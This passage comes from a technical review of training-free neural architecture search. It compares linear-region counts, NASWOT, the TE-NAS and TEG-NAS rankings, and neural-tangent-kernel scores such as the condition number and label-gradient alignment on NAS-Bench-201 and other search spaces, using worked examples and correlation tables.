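Across all the architectures in NAS-Bench-201, the region count has a Kendall's tau of 0.50 with test accuracy, so it orders about 75% of pairs correctly, slightly more than the 71% for the kernel's condition number. Both measures favour 3-by-3 convolutions, but the condition number also favours skip connections, while the region count also favours 1-by-1 convolutions. This second preference of the region count would be expected if the count depends mainly on the number of units. With the same number of channels, a 1-by-1 convolution produces as many values for ReLU units to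 act on as a 3-by-3 one does, with a ninth of the weights.

However, the method has a serious flaw because the number of distinct patterns cannot exceed the number of inputs. Two images share a pattern only if they agree on every unit, which almost never happens in a network with tens of thousands of units. With 5,000 ordinary images, nearly every architecture would score exactly 5,000, so the method could not rank them. Peng, Song and colleagues (2026) describe this limit in *Zero-Shot Neural Network Evaluation with Sample-Wise Activation Patterns*, and their own score is designed to raise it. They note that methods of this kind need very small inputs to avoid the limit, and cite Chen and colleagues' use of inputs with one channel and 3 by 3 pixels.

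The code supports this. Chen and colleagues' paper refers only to images, but a line of their program, reproduced in Lightrun's *Calculating number of linear regions*, sets the input size to 1,000 single-channel images of 3 by 3 pixels and the number of batches, apparently, to three. The score would then come from 3,000 inputs of nine numbers each. In the same discussion, a user complains that the program returns the same number for every network. The user doesn't say what inputs they used, but larger images would produce this result because of the ceiling.

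Shrinking the inputs removes the ties, but the score then describes a somewhat different network from the one that will be trained, doing something unlike its eventual task. A single 3-by-3 filter can cover the whole of a 3-by-3 image but less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 image. A network built for colour images also expects three channels, so it has to be modified to accept a single channel.

Even without ties, the count is a poor estimate of the total number of regions. Suppose the inputs to the three-unit network are -3, -2, -1, 2 and 3. The first three fall in the region below 0 and the other two in the region above 1.5, so the count is two, although the network has five regions. With inputs of -1, 0.2, 0.7, 1.2 and 2, the count would be five. The procedure measures how often sampled inputs fall into the same region, which depends on the sizes of the regions and on where the inputs lie. A network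 with a few huge regions and millions of tiny ones would get a low score. Xiong and colleagues used two billion points on a network of 22 units, so a few thousand points can hardly be enough to estimate the total for a real architecture.

This weakens the score's connection to the theory, but the score still correlates with accuracy (a tau of 0.50), and how finely a network divides the part of the space where the inputs lie may well matter more than the total number of regions. Chen and colleagues also scored 20,000 random architectures from the DARTS space and found that the region count favours wide, shallow cells, whereas the worst-case theory would suggest the opposite. The result fits better with research on typical networks, in which depth adds little or nothing to the count.

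### Measuring how far apart the patterns are

Counting distinct patterns throws away most of the information in them. Two inputs that disagree on one unit out of 50,000 count as different, and so do two that disagree on half of them. Mellor, Turner and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Architecture Search without Training*, use the size of the disagreement instead. Their score, known as NASWOT, takes a batch of inputs and builds a matrix K with one row and one column for each input:

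K_ij = (number of ReLU units) - (number of units on which the patterns of inputs i and j differ)

Each entry of K is the number of units on which two patterns agree, so the diagonal entries equal the total number of units. The score is the logarithm of the determinant of K. The determinant is large when the rows are very different and zero when two rows are identical.

Take the inputs -1, 0.2 and 2 in the three-unit network. Writing 1 for on and 0 for off, their patterns are 000, 100 and 110. The first and second patterns agree on two units, the second and third on two, and the first and third on one. The rows of K are therefore (3, 2, 1), (2, 3, 2) and (1, 2, 3), and the determinant is

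3(9 - 4) - 2(6 - 2) + 1(4 - 3) = 8

If two inputs lie in the same region, as inputs 2 and 3 do, their rows are identical. The determinant is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, however well separated the other inputs are.

Moving the middle input from 0.2 to 0.7 changes its pattern to 101. Each pair of patterns then agrees on exactly one unit, and the determinant rises from 8 to 20. The network still has five regions, and the three inputs still have three distinct patterns, but the NASWOT score rises because those patterns are further apart. NASWOT therefore measures how well an untrained network separates its inputs, not how many regions the network has.

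Mellor and colleagues justify the score by arguing that the more two inputs' activation patterns have in common, the harder it is for the network to learn to tell the inputs apart, and that inputs in the same region are especially hard to separate. On this reading, the score measures trainability at least as much as expressivity. Their argument resembles the one about nearly parallel gradients in the case for the kernel. The score's main practical advantage is that it isn't capped at the number of inputs. It can distinguish between architectures even when every image has its own pattern, so it works on images of normal size.

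Mellor and colleagues compared the score with validation accuracy, usually for 1,000 random architectures per search space. The NDS rows below are named after the earlier search papers that supplied their network cells, and the last column converts tau to the share of architecture pairs that the score ranks in the right order.

| Search space | Images | Kendall's tau | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
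| NAS-Bench-201 | CIFAR-10 | 0.574 | 79% |
| NAS-Bench-201 | CIFAR-100 | 0.611 | 81% |
| NAS-Bench-201 | ImageNet-16-120 | 0.549 | 77% |
| NAS-Bench-101 | CIFAR-10 | 0.285 | 64% |
| NDS, DARTS | CIFAR-10 | 0.467 | 73% |
| NDS, PNAS | CIFAR-10 | 0.382 | 69% |
| NDS, ENAS | CIFAR-10 | 0.365 | 68% |
| NDS, NASNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.304 | 65% |
| NDS, AmoebaNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.223 | 61% |
| NDS, DARTS (121 networks) | ImageNet | 0.535 | 77% |

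The score correlates positively with accuracy in every search space, which was not true of every rival. Two gradient-based scores that Mellor and colleagues tried on the NDS spaces fluctuated much more from one space to another. But the strength of the linear-region score's correlation still varies widely. The score does best on NAS-Bench-201, where most researchers test their measures, and is only modestly better than chance on the AmoebaNet cells.

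NASWOT scores randomly chosen architectures and keeps the one with the highest score. In *Neural Architecture Search without Training*, this took 30 seconds with 100 candidates from NAS-Bench-201. The chosen network averaged 92.81% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 86.61% for an architecture picked at random. The best of the 100 candidates would have averaged 93.84%, so NASWOT achieved most of the possible gain over random choice.

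Mellor and colleagues also checked how stable the score is, using ten architectures spread across the accuracy range of NAS-Bench-201. Changing the batch of images or the random starting weights added some noise, but the better architectures were still distinguishable. Replacing the images with random noise had little effect on the general trend. They then trained ten other networks, all with validation accuracy above 90%, and followed the score over 100 epochs. It rose sharply in the first few epochs and then levelled off, and the networks' ranking by score stayed fairly stable. Together with Hanin and Rolnick's counts, this suggests that activation patterns at initialisation carry some information about the trained network.

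Mellor and colleagues take the noise result as a sign that the score reflects the architecture rather than the data. This is a strength in a general ranking tool, but it is somewhat at odds with the explanation that the score works by measuring how well a network separates inputs. A classifier should separate cats from dogs but not one cat from another. NASWOT uses no labels, so it rewards both kinds of separation equally, and it hardly matters whether the inputs are real images. A network that made every image look unrelated to every other would score very well, yet Xiao and colleagues' deep networks with large starting weights did roughly that and failed to generalise. Standard search spaces may contain few such networks.

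The number of units also affects the score directly. If one network has twice as many units as another, and each pair of inputs agrees on the same share of units in both networks, every entry of K doubles. For a batch of 128 images, this adds 128 × log 2, or about 89, to the score. The architectures in NAS-Bench-201 score between roughly 1,300 and 1,700 on CIFAR-10, so an extra 89 could move a network far up the ranking even if it doesn't separate the inputs any better.

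Yang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Training-free NAS Metrics*, treat NASWOT and the pattern count as two estimates of the number of linear regions. On NAS-Bench-201 the tau between them is 0.56, which they consider high. The two scores still rank about 22% of pairs in opposite orders, perhaps because the pattern count measures how often inputs share a region, while NASWOT measures how far apart their patterns are. Both scores also correlate with the parameter count, NASWOT more strongly.

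## The case for using both measures together

A network needs to be both trainable and expressive, so a score for one property cannot rule out a network that lacks the other. Chen and colleagues therefore combined the condition number and the region count in a search method called TE-NAS. The combination is useful only if the two measures give wrong predictions for different architectures.

### Which operations each measure favours

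The two measures seem to differ, since in NAS-Bench-201 selecting by condition number favours skip connections and selecting by region count favours 1-by-1 convolutions. This makes sense because a skip connection adds no ReLU units, and so creates no regions of its own, whereas a 1-by-1 convolution adds both units and weights that the network has to learn.

Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023) examined this more closely in *Understanding and Accelerating Neural Architecture Search With Training-Free and Theory-Grounded Metrics*, a follow-up that presents their method, TEG-NAS. They compared the cells that ranked in the top 10% on only one of the study's measures. Cells that ranked this high only on the condition number had fewer convolutions than those that did so only on the region count. They were also much shallower, meaning that the longest path through the cell had fewer connections. This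 comparison exaggerates the contrast because it leaves out every cell on which the measures agree.

The measures also overlap more in the DARTS space. Chen and colleagues found that wide, shallow cells score better there on both the condition number and the region count, so combining the two adds less information.

### Adding ranks instead of values

Condition numbers in NAS-Bench-201 go up to around 800,000, while a region count cannot exceed the few thousand inputs used to compute it. If a search added the raw values, the condition number would almost entirely determine the sum. Rescaling both measures to a common range would solve this, but their ranges across the search space are unknown before the search. Chen and colleagues instead rank the candidates on each measure and add the two ranks.

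Across NAS-Bench-201, this sum of ranks correlates with test accuracy much more strongly than either measure alone. Chen and colleagues also tried weighting the two ranks unequally, but kept equal weights because they gave the best results. The search involves no training, but the choice of equal weights depended on the accuracies of trained networks.

### Pruning one large network

The simplest way to use the combined score would be to compute it for many random cells and keep the best. But with n possible operations on each of E connections, there are n^E cells, so the number grows exponentially with the number of connections. TE-NAS avoids this by starting from a supernet, a single network that has every operation on every connection at once, and removing operations until only one is left on each connection:

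1. Compute the condition number and the region count of the current network.
2. Remove one operation temporarily and compute both again. Do this for every remaining operation.
3. Rank the operations by how much the condition number falls without them, largest fall first. Removing an operation near the top of this list makes the network easier to train.
4. Rank them again by how many regions the network loses without them, smallest loss first. Operations near the top of this list add little expressivity.
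5. Add the two ranks, and on each connection permanently remove the operation with the lowest sum.
6. Repeat until each connection has one operation.

The invented figures below are for four operations on one connection.

| Operation removed | Fall in condition number | Rank | Regions lost | Rank | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-by-1 convolution | 300 | 1 | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| Average pooling | 280 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
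| 3-by-3 convolution | 200 | 3 | 20 | 4 | 7 |
| Skip connection | -100 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Average pooling has the lowest sum, so the algorithm removes it. Removing it helps trainability almost as much as removing the 1-by-1 convolution would, and the network loses almost no regions. If the algorithm instead used raw values, subtracting the regions lost from the fall in the condition number, the 1-by-1 convolution would score 285 and pooling 279. The algorithm would then remove the 1-by-1 convolution, and the region count would have had hardly any influence on the choice.

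NAS-Bench-201 has five options on each of six connections, so the four rounds test 30, 24, 18 and 12 removals, for a total of 84 tests, compared with 15,625 possible cells. With n options on each of E connections, the number of tests is E(n(n + 1)/2 - 1), which is proportional to the number of connections. Chen and colleagues give the number as n × E, which counts only the first round. A cell with 14 connections and eight options on each would need 490 tests, compared with about 4.4 trillion possible cells.

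Chen and colleagues assume that the supernet is the most expressive network in the search, because it has the most units and weights, but it is also hard to train. In their plots, the first few rounds of pruning reduce the condition number quickly. Once it levels off, the later rounds are mostly aimed at preserving the region count. In one plot from their slides, the condition-number scale runs up to 1,600, while the region counts span only about 3,250 to 3,300. These counts exceed the 3,000 inputs that the published line of code implies, so this search probably used the 5,000 that the paper describes.

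The evidence for this pruning procedure is weaker than the evidence for the sum of ranks. The correlations with accuracy were measured on finished cells, which have one operation on each connection, but the search relies on changes in the measures in a network that has several. An operation might seem dispensable only because others on the same connection do a similar job. The algorithm never restores an operation it has removed, so the final cell may not have the best combined score in the search space.

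### What the searches found

Chen and colleagues ran TE-NAS four times on each of the three NAS-Bench-201 datasets. The table gives average test accuracies. GDAS is a gradient-based search method, like DARTS, and the ResNet is a standard design that needs no search.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-16-120 | Search time (GPU-seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TE-NAS | 93.9% | 71.24% | 42.38% | 1,558 |
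| GDAS | 93.61% | 70.70% | 41.84% | 28,926 |
| NASWOT, 1,000 candidates | 92.96% | 69.98% | 44.44% | 306 |
| ResNet | 93.97% | 70.86% | 43.63% | none |
| Best cell in the benchmark | 94.37% | 73.51% | 47.31% | not applicable |

TE-NAS is slightly more accurate than GDAS on all three datasets and about 19 times faster. Its advantage over the ResNet, which requires no search, is much less clear. TE-NAS is 0.4 points more accurate on CIFAR-100, roughly equal on CIFAR-10, and 1.25 points less accurate on ImageNet-16-120. The best cell on ImageNet-16-120 is almost five points more accurate than the one TE-NAS finds.

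The NASWOT row comes from the preprint of the follow-up, which Chen, Gong and colleagues (2021) released under the same title. The original TE-NAS paper compared its method with a NASWOT search of only 25 candidates, which reached 37.07% on ImageNet-16-120. With 1,000 candidates, NASWOT takes a fifth as long as TE-NAS and is more accurate on that dataset, but it is still less accurate on the other two.

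The results in the larger DARTS space are more impressive. On CIFAR-10, TE-NAS found a network with a test error of 2.63% in 0.05 GPU-days, or a little over an hour. PC-DARTS, a faster variant of DARTS, reached 2.57% in 0.1 GPU-days. On ImageNet, TE-NAS took four GPU-hours and reached a top-1 error of 24.5%, the share of images for which the network's first choice of class was wrong. PC-DARTS reached 24.2%, but its search took 3.8 GPU-days, more than 20 times as long. These times do not include training the chosen network.

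Chen and colleagues got an ImageNet error of 24.5% when they searched on ImageNet, but 26.2% when they searched on CIFAR-10 and trained the resulting design on ImageNet. Their tables for the DARTS space don't include randomly chosen architectures, so it is hard to say how much of the accuracy comes from the measures and how much from a search space that contains many good networks.

### Does each measure add something?

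Chen and colleagues tested whether TE-NAS needs both measures by repeating the CIFAR-100 search with only one of them, and then with other ways of combining them.

| What the pruning used | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Condition number only | 69.25% | 1.29 |
| Region count only | 70.48% | 0.29 |
| Sum of the two ranks | 71.24% | 0.56 |
| Lower of the two ranks | 70.75% | 0.73 |
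| Higher of the two ranks | 70.33% | 1.09 |
| Sum of the raw changes | 70.47% | 0.68 |

Using both measures gave the best result, but it beat the region count alone by only 0.76 points. If each figure is an average of four runs, as in the main results, that gain is about 2.4 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive with so few runs. Adding the ranks beat using the lower rank by about one standard error, so the experiment does not clearly show that adding them is the best rule.

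The comparison with raw changes may not be fair either. The paper's formula adds the fall in the condition number to the fall in the region count, although a lower condition number is better and a lower region count is worse. If the experiment followed the formula literally, an improvement in one measure offset an improvement in the other.

### Adding a measure of generalisation

Neither measure concerns new images, so TEG-NAS adds a third score, the test error of kernel regression. It comes from the same theory as the condition number. If the kernel of a very wide network stays constant and training continues until the network fits its training images perfectly, the expected output for a new image x is

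K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y

X is the set of training images, and y is their labels. K(X, X) is the kernel matrix for the training images, and K(x, X) is the row of inner products between the new image's gradient and the training images' gradients. The score is the average squared difference between these predictions and the true labels of images outside the training batch, so a lower score is better.

Suppose two training images, A with label 1 and B with label -1, have perpendicular gradients of length 1. A new image with true label 1 resembles A, so its gradient has an inner product of 0.8 with A's and 0 with B's. The prediction is then 0.8, and the squared error is 0.04. If the new image's gradient is instead perpendicular to both, the prediction is 0 and the squared error is 1.

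The condition number is 1, its ideal value, in both cases, so it misses the failure to generalise that Xiao and colleagues found in deep networks with large starting weights. Kernel regression detects this failure. Unlike the other two measures, it also uses labels, so it can reflect whether images with similar gradients belong to the same class.

Chen and colleagues compute the score using only the gradients for the last layer's weights. In an ordinary linear last layer, these gradients are the values the layer receives. The score is therefore close to the test error of a network whose last layer learns while all its other layers keep their random weights. Normal training is very different, because the earlier layers learn too. Chen and colleagues say they use the score to compare networks, not to predict how well each will finally generalise.

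The cells that did well only on the kernel-regression score had many convolutions, like those that did well on the region count, but were shallow, like those that did well on the condition number.

Adding the score to TE-NAS raised accuracy on ImageNet-16-120 from 42.38% to 44.11%, slightly above the ResNet. The gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were at most 0.2 points, and the search took about twice as long. In the DARTS space, the ImageNet error of a design found on CIFAR-10 fell from 26.2% to 23.6%.

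In the preprint, Chen and colleagues also tested every combination of the three measures on CIFAR-100. For these experiments they replaced pruning with reinforcement learning, in which a controller proposes cells and learns from their scores.

| Measures used | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Region count | 69.06% | 2.15 |
| Condition number | 69.27% | 0.73 |
| Kernel regression | 69.68% | 0.88 |
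| Condition number and region count | 69.89% | 0.98 |
| Region count and kernel regression | 70.00% | 0.42 |
| Condition number and kernel regression | 70.18% | 0.04 |
| All three | 70.42% | 0.36 |

Adding a measure raised the average every time, whichever measures the search already used. Most of these gains were small compared with the variation between runs, but their consistency is probably the best evidence that the measures complement each other.

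The choice of search method seems to matter at least as much as the choice of measures. Using the condition number and the region count together gave 71.24% accuracy with pruning but 69.89% with reinforcement learning. The region count was the better single measure with pruning but the worse one with reinforcement learning. Even with all three measures, the reinforcement-learning search did not match the ResNet's 70.86%. However, it beat the same search guided by accuracy after one epoch of training. That search averaged 68.4% and took more than five times as long.

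### Why the condition number's correlation changed

The follow-up reports a Kendall's tau of -0.59 between the condition number and accuracy on NAS-Bench-201, where the original paper reported -0.42. At the new value, the condition number orders about 80% of pairs of networks correctly instead of 71%, which would put it level with NASWOT. The change of 0.17 is also twice the gap between the condition number and the region count in the original paper, so a ranking of the two measures based on that gap could easily depend on the experimental set-up.

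Neither paper explains the difference. Random sampling of architectures is unlikely to have caused it unless one of the samples was very small, because with 1,000 architectures it would typically shift tau by only about 0.02. The dataset could account for some of the difference, since -0.42 is for CIFAR-100 and the text of the follow-up does not name a dataset for -0.59. But NASWOT's tau varies by only about 0.06 across the three datasets in NAS-Bench-201, so a change of dataset may not explain the whole difference.

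Noise in the score is another possible cause. The original procedure uses a single batch of images, while the follow-up averages over three independent batches. Averaging would make the score less sensitive to a batch that happens to contain two very similar images. If this is the reason, the higher figure is a fairer estimate of how well the condition number predicts accuracy. Computing both versions on the same architectures would show whether noise explains the difference.

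### From training accuracy to test accuracy

Chen and colleagues attribute the success of their original measures to the close link between training and test accuracy in NAS-Bench-201, not to the measures capturing generalisation. If that is right, the measures should correlate more strongly with training accuracy than with test accuracy. A score that captures generalisation should correlate more strongly with test accuracy.

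The follow-up's results mostly agree with this. Chen and colleagues found that the region count correlates more strongly with training accuracy and kernel regression more strongly with test accuracy. The condition number does not show the expected difference, since they report a correlation of -0.59 with both training and test accuracy.

NAS-Bench-201 is a poor test of the argument, however, because a score that predicts either training or test accuracy there will tend to predict both. Kernel regression, for example, is meant to measure generalisation but also correlates strongly with training accuracy. Test accuracies on CIFAR-100 range from about 1%, which is chance level, to above 70%, and the cells at the bottom probably fail to fit even their training images. One cause is that a connection can be assigned no operation, which can block both the signal and the gradients. In one example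 from the follow-up, replacing the missing operation with a skip connection or a 1-by-1 convolution improved a cell's poor scores and its test accuracy. A measure could therefore do well on this benchmark mainly by detecting such broken cells.

Shu, Dai and colleagues write that training-free measures in general perform competitively, but that no theory explains why. A more direct test would be to compare only networks with about the same training accuracy and see whether the measures still predict which ones do better on new images. Neither TE-NAS nor TEG-NAS includes that comparison.

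## The objection that the kernel at initialisation does not describe the trained network

Every score computed from the kernel at initialisation relies on a result that holds only if the kernel stays the same during training. Mok and colleagues argue that it doesn't in the networks people search over. They found that the kernels of real architectures change quickly in the first few epochs. The most accurate architectures also gain the most from this change, so a score computed before training misses much of what makes them good. The scores also did far worse on other search spaces, where few people had tested them, than on NAS-Bench-201.

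### What a fixed kernel rules out

*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the main complaint about the fixed-kernel theory, which is that the network it describes "does not learn features". A network learns features when its hidden layers come to respond to useful properties of the images, such as fur or wheels, which random weights pick up only by accident. If the kernel is fixed, the hidden layers' responses stay close to their starting values. If architectures differ mainly in how well they learn features, the starting kernel cannot be used to measure that difference.

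Real networks depart from the theory partly because they are narrow. The networks in NAS-Bench-201 have 16, 32 and 64 channels in their three stages, while the residual network that Lee and colleagues found to follow the constant-kernel approximation had 1,024. The formal guarantees require much greater widths. In one improved theorem in the survey by Golikov and colleagues, the required width grows with the fourth power of the number of training images. For 100 images that is 100 million units, ignoring constant factors, though the survey describes this bound as far from realistically tight.

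Even in a very wide network, the kernel at initialisation may not describe the trained network, because ordinary networks scale their weights differently from the theory. The theory divides by √n, where n is the width, whereas ordinary networks use smaller starting weights. In a network with one hidden layer, the output weights then start at around 1/√n but receive updates of around 1, so training soon moves them far from their starting values. Golikov and colleagues show that even when such a network is infinitely wide, its kernel keeps changing during training, after being divided by n to stop it from growing with width. Widening the network would bring it within the theory only if the learning rate were also reduced.

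### How much the kernels change

Mok and colleagues compare the kernel after t epochs, K_t, with the starting kernel, K_0, in two ways:

- Kernel correlation is the ordinary correlation between matching entries, Cov(K_0, K_t) / (σ(K_0) σ(K_t)). It is 1 if nothing has changed.
- Relative kernel difference is |K_t - K_0| / |K_0|, which is 0 if nothing has changed.

They followed five random architectures through 100 epochs on each of three image datasets. The correlation fell rapidly in the first epochs and then levelled off. The relative difference rose noticeably at first and stopped rising around the middle of training. The drop in correlation was clearer on the more complex datasets.

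This establishes that the kernels change, but neither the relative difference nor the correlation shows whether the condition number changes. In the earlier two-image example, with an inner product of 0.9 and a condition number of 19, doubling every entry of the kernel gives a relative difference of 1 but leaves the condition number unchanged. Adding 1 to every entry keeps the correlation at 1 but raises the condition number to 39. The experiment is also small, and its description mentions a single validation image. If this is literally true, the kernels were built only from the gradients of one image's class outputs and could not show how the relations between different images changed.

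Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) give stronger evidence in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*. They trained a 20-layer ResNet normally for some time, then froze its kernel and continued training with the linear approximation around that point. The kernel learned in the first three or four epochs outperformed the starting one by a factor of three, which would not happen if the starting kernel were already good enough. A kernel frozen after 15% to 45% of the training time did as well as full training. They found similar results for other residual networks and a simple convolutional one.

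Kernels also grow during training, and a larger kernel means faster learning, so the benefit could have come from size alone. *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (2021) tested this by scaling the starting kernel up to the size of the final one and simulating training with it. The scaled kernel still could not match the network. The benefit must therefore come at least partly from changes in which images have similar gradients, and the kernel's mean entry, Frobenius norm and trace give little information about which images those are.

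### The test in other search spaces

Mok and colleagues point out that earlier demonstrations of these measures had relied on NAS-Bench-201 alone. They took 1,000 random architectures from each of several search spaces and compared the scores with final test accuracy. They reversed the sign of the condition number, so a positive tau means that a measure works as intended. On NAS-Bench-201 they reproduced the published results. The other spaces gave these values of Kendall's tau:

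| Search space | Negated condition number | Pairs it orders correctly | Mean entry | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101 | 0.094 | 55% | -0.023 | -0.022 |
| NDS, DARTS | 0.145 | 57% | 0.062 | 0.234 |
| NDS, ENAS | 0.162 | 58% | 0.037 | 0.065 |
| NDS, NASNet | 0.146 | 57% | -0.075 | -0.073 |
| NDS, AmoebaNet | 0.013 | 51% | 0.158 | 0.157 |

With 1,000 architectures, chance moves tau by about 0.02, so the condition number's result on the AmoebaNet cells and the two negative values on NAS-Bench-101 are indistinguishable from no relationship. The negative values on NASNet are tiny but probably real, and they mean that a higher score goes with slightly lower accuracy. No measure is best in every space, so someone searching a new space, with no accuracies to check against, couldn't tell which one to trust.

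I don't think this table proves that changing kernels cause the failures, and Mok and colleagues offer the link as a conjecture.

They measured the kernel changes on the three datasets of NAS-Bench-201, the same space where the condition number works, so a changing kernel is evidently not enough to ruin a ranking. Connecting the two findings would require showing that kernels change more, or more unevenly across architectures, in the spaces where the scores fail.

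### Batch normalisation and starting weights

The scores also depend on choices unrelated to the architecture, such as the mode of the batch normalisation layers. In training mode, these layers normalise each value using the average and spread of the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images. Suppose a unit receives 1 for the first of two images and 3 for the second. The layer turns the 1 into -1, and a ReLU after it is off for the first image. If the second image gives -1 instead, the 1 stays at 1 and the ReLU is on. The kernel is defined using a separate gradient for each image, and in this mode the gradients are not quite separate.

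In evaluation mode, a batch normalisation layer uses averages stored during training. An untrained network has none, so the software uses default values and the layer leaves its input almost unchanged. The kernel then describes a network effectively without batch normalisation, although the network will be trained with it.

Mok and colleagues found that the best mode depends on the measure. On NAS-Bench-201, the condition number generally had a high correlation with accuracy in evaluation mode, while the mean and the norm did better in training mode. Their main comparison across search spaces uses the better mode for each measure, so it somewhat overstates how well the measures predict accuracy.

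The choice of random starting weights also matters. Mok and colleagues compared three schemes for setting them on NAS-Bench-201: Kaiming, Xavier (another standard scheme, which adjusts the weights to the size of each layer) and a plain Gaussian. All three measures changed somewhat when Kaiming was swapped for Xavier. With the Gaussian, the correlations of the mean and the norm fell close to zero, while that of the condition number fell less.

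They call this unexpected because the theory assumes Gaussian weights, but the theory also divides by √n. If the plain Gaussian had the same spread in every layer, signals would grow or shrink according to each layer's width, and this would largely determine the kernel's overall size. The mean and the norm depend on that size but the condition number does not, which would explain the difference.

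### Label-gradient alignment

Mok and colleagues propose a replacement, label-gradient alignment (LGA), which measures whether images of the same class have similar gradients. It needs a second matrix, L, in which L_ij is 1 if images i and j belong to the same class and -1 if they don't. LGA is the correlation between the entries of the two matrices:

LGA = Σ(K_ij - K̄)(L_ij - L̄) / √(Σ(K_ij - K̄)² × Σ(L_ij - L̄)²)

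K̄ and L̄ are the average entries, and the sums run over all pairs of images.

This example uses four images: a cat indoors, a cat outdoors, a dog indoors and a dog outdoors. All the gradients have length 1, and the table gives three possible sets of inner products between them. The last column shows the number of steps needed to cut the error a hundredfold. It assumes targets of 1 for cats and -1 for dogs, outputs that start at zero, a fixed kernel and a learning rate of 1/λ_max.

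| Inner products between different images | Condition number | LGA | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every pair | 5 | 0.58 | about 21 |
| 0.8 for the same animal, 0.2 otherwise | 11 | 0.98 | about 5 |
| 0.8 for the same background, 0.2 otherwise | 11 | 0.14 | about 48 |

The condition number ranks the kernel with equal inner products first and does not distinguish the other two, although one of them learns the labels about ten times faster than the other. LGA ranks all three correctly. A network whose kernel moves from the top row to the middle row during training has learned a useful feature.

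The theory behind LGA comes from Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* For a fixed kernel, a bound on the gap between training and test error grows with

S = Σ (v_k · y)² / λ_k

where y is the list of labels and v_k is the eigenvector with eigenvalue λ_k. S is small if the labels lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Since S is hard to compute when some eigenvalues are tiny, they use the alignment yᵀKy instead, and prove that S is at least |y|⁴ / yᵀKy. High alignment therefore leaves room for a small S but doesn't guarantee one. Xu and colleagues' argument for the Frobenius norm has the same gap.

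To see which architectures benefit from training, Mok and colleagues tracked LGA in 200 architectures from each of three groups in NAS-Bench-201. LGA rose sharply in the group with an average accuracy of 93.60%, rose slightly in the group averaging 77.11%, and stayed flat in the group averaging 11.55%. The last group's accuracy is barely above the 10% expected by chance with ten classes, so its kernels could hardly have learned anything. The difference between the other two groups is more informative, though it may partly be a result of successful learning rather than its cause.

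In all five other spaces, LGA after one epoch of training ranked architectures much better than the measures that use the kernel at initialisation. The table shows its results next to those Mellor and colleagues reported for NASWOT, which compares activation patterns at initialisation. The comparison is rough because they used validation accuracy and their own samples.

| Search space | Tau of LGA after one epoch | Pairs ordered correctly | Tau of NASWOT at initialisation |
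|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101 | 0.308 | 65% | 0.285 |
| NDS, DARTS | 0.408 | 70% | 0.467 |
| NDS, ENAS | 0.416 | 71% | 0.365 |
| NDS, NASNet | 0.357 | 68% | 0.304 |
| NDS, AmoebaNet | 0.396 | 70% | 0.223 |

LGA loses two advantages of the original measures because it needs labels and some training of every candidate. NASWOT needs neither, yet it comes close to LGA in most of these spaces and beats it in one. Untrained networks in these spaces evidently contain useful information that the kernel scores do not capture.

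Computing the older scores at initialisation is only part of their problem. On NAS-Bench-201, Mok and colleagues recomputed every measure after one, three, five and ten epochs, and only LGA improved steadily on all three datasets. If the condition number failed only because it describes the wrong kernel, computing it from a partly trained kernel should have helped too. They conclude that a score that doesn't use labels cannot capture the direction in which the kernel is moving.

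LGA works well as a search tool but takes considerable compute. Mok and colleagues trained 100 random architectures for five epochs each and kept the one with the highest LGA. This reached 94.03% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 71.56% on CIFAR-100 and 46.30% on ImageNet-16-120, ahead of TE-NAS on all three, and took about 54 GPU-seconds per candidate on CIFAR-10. They write that three epochs also beat the searches based on starting kernels, but in their table TE-NAS beats that version on both CIFAR datasets. More seriously, the comparison across the five spaces omits validation accuracy after the same single epoch, which anyone who has trained the network could easily measure.

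### Whether a ranking needs a fixed kernel

Defenders of the kernel at initialisation can concede that it changes during training, because a search needs only the order of the architectures. Golikov and colleagues argue that a noisy and biased estimate of the condition number is good enough, since a search uses it mainly to discard very weak networks, and that any positive correlation with performance is sufficient. The condition number meets this standard in four of the five new spaces, but only narrowly, ordering 55% to 58% of pairs correctly, and it does not meet it on the AmoebaNet cells.

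Chen and colleagues hypothesise that the architecture itself fixes some aspects of trainability, because it controls how well gradients flow through the network. If so, the order might survive training, since training changes the weights but does not add a missing skip connection. A network that gradients can barely pass through may also never reach the stage at which its kernel improves. This is a sensible argument for a measure that detects bad networks, but it is weaker among networks that all train well, where differences in feature learning may matter more.

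*Unifying and Boosting Gradient-Based Training-Free Neural Architecture Search* (2022) argues that the kernel theory should apply to complex search spaces because later proofs extend it to any reasonable architecture, including recurrent and graph networks. That answers the worry that search spaces contain unusual designs, but not the worry about width. The trace-based score of Shu and colleagues has the same limitation.

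The best evidence for the defenders comes from Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, who found that a starting kernel can rank tasks correctly by difficulty even when it gets the accuracies wrong. They made a series of tasks by relabelling the CIFAR-10 images, using the sign of a different eigenvector of the starting kernel as the label in each task. Networks of several designs did worse on the tasks with smaller eigenvalues, as the kernel predicted, and a ResNet-18 also took longer to learn them. But a search has to rank architectures on a given task, which this experiment did not test. Two architectures could agree about which tasks are hard and still differ in how much they gain from feature learning on any one of them.

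The same paper also complicates the critics' case. Training aligned the kernel with the labels the network had to learn, which sped up learning but did not always improve accuracy on new images. On the task built from the 400th eigenvector, a linear model using the trained kernel learned faster than one using the starting kernel but had a much lower test accuracy. On a more natural task, with the ten CIFAR-10 classes split into two groups, the change in the kernel greatly improved test accuracy for some networks. Real networks outperformed their starting kernels mostly when training sets were larger, so a starting kernel may be a better guide when data are scarce.

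### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly supports the critics' claim that the starting kernel does not resemble the trained one, but these papers study individual networks and don't rank architectures.

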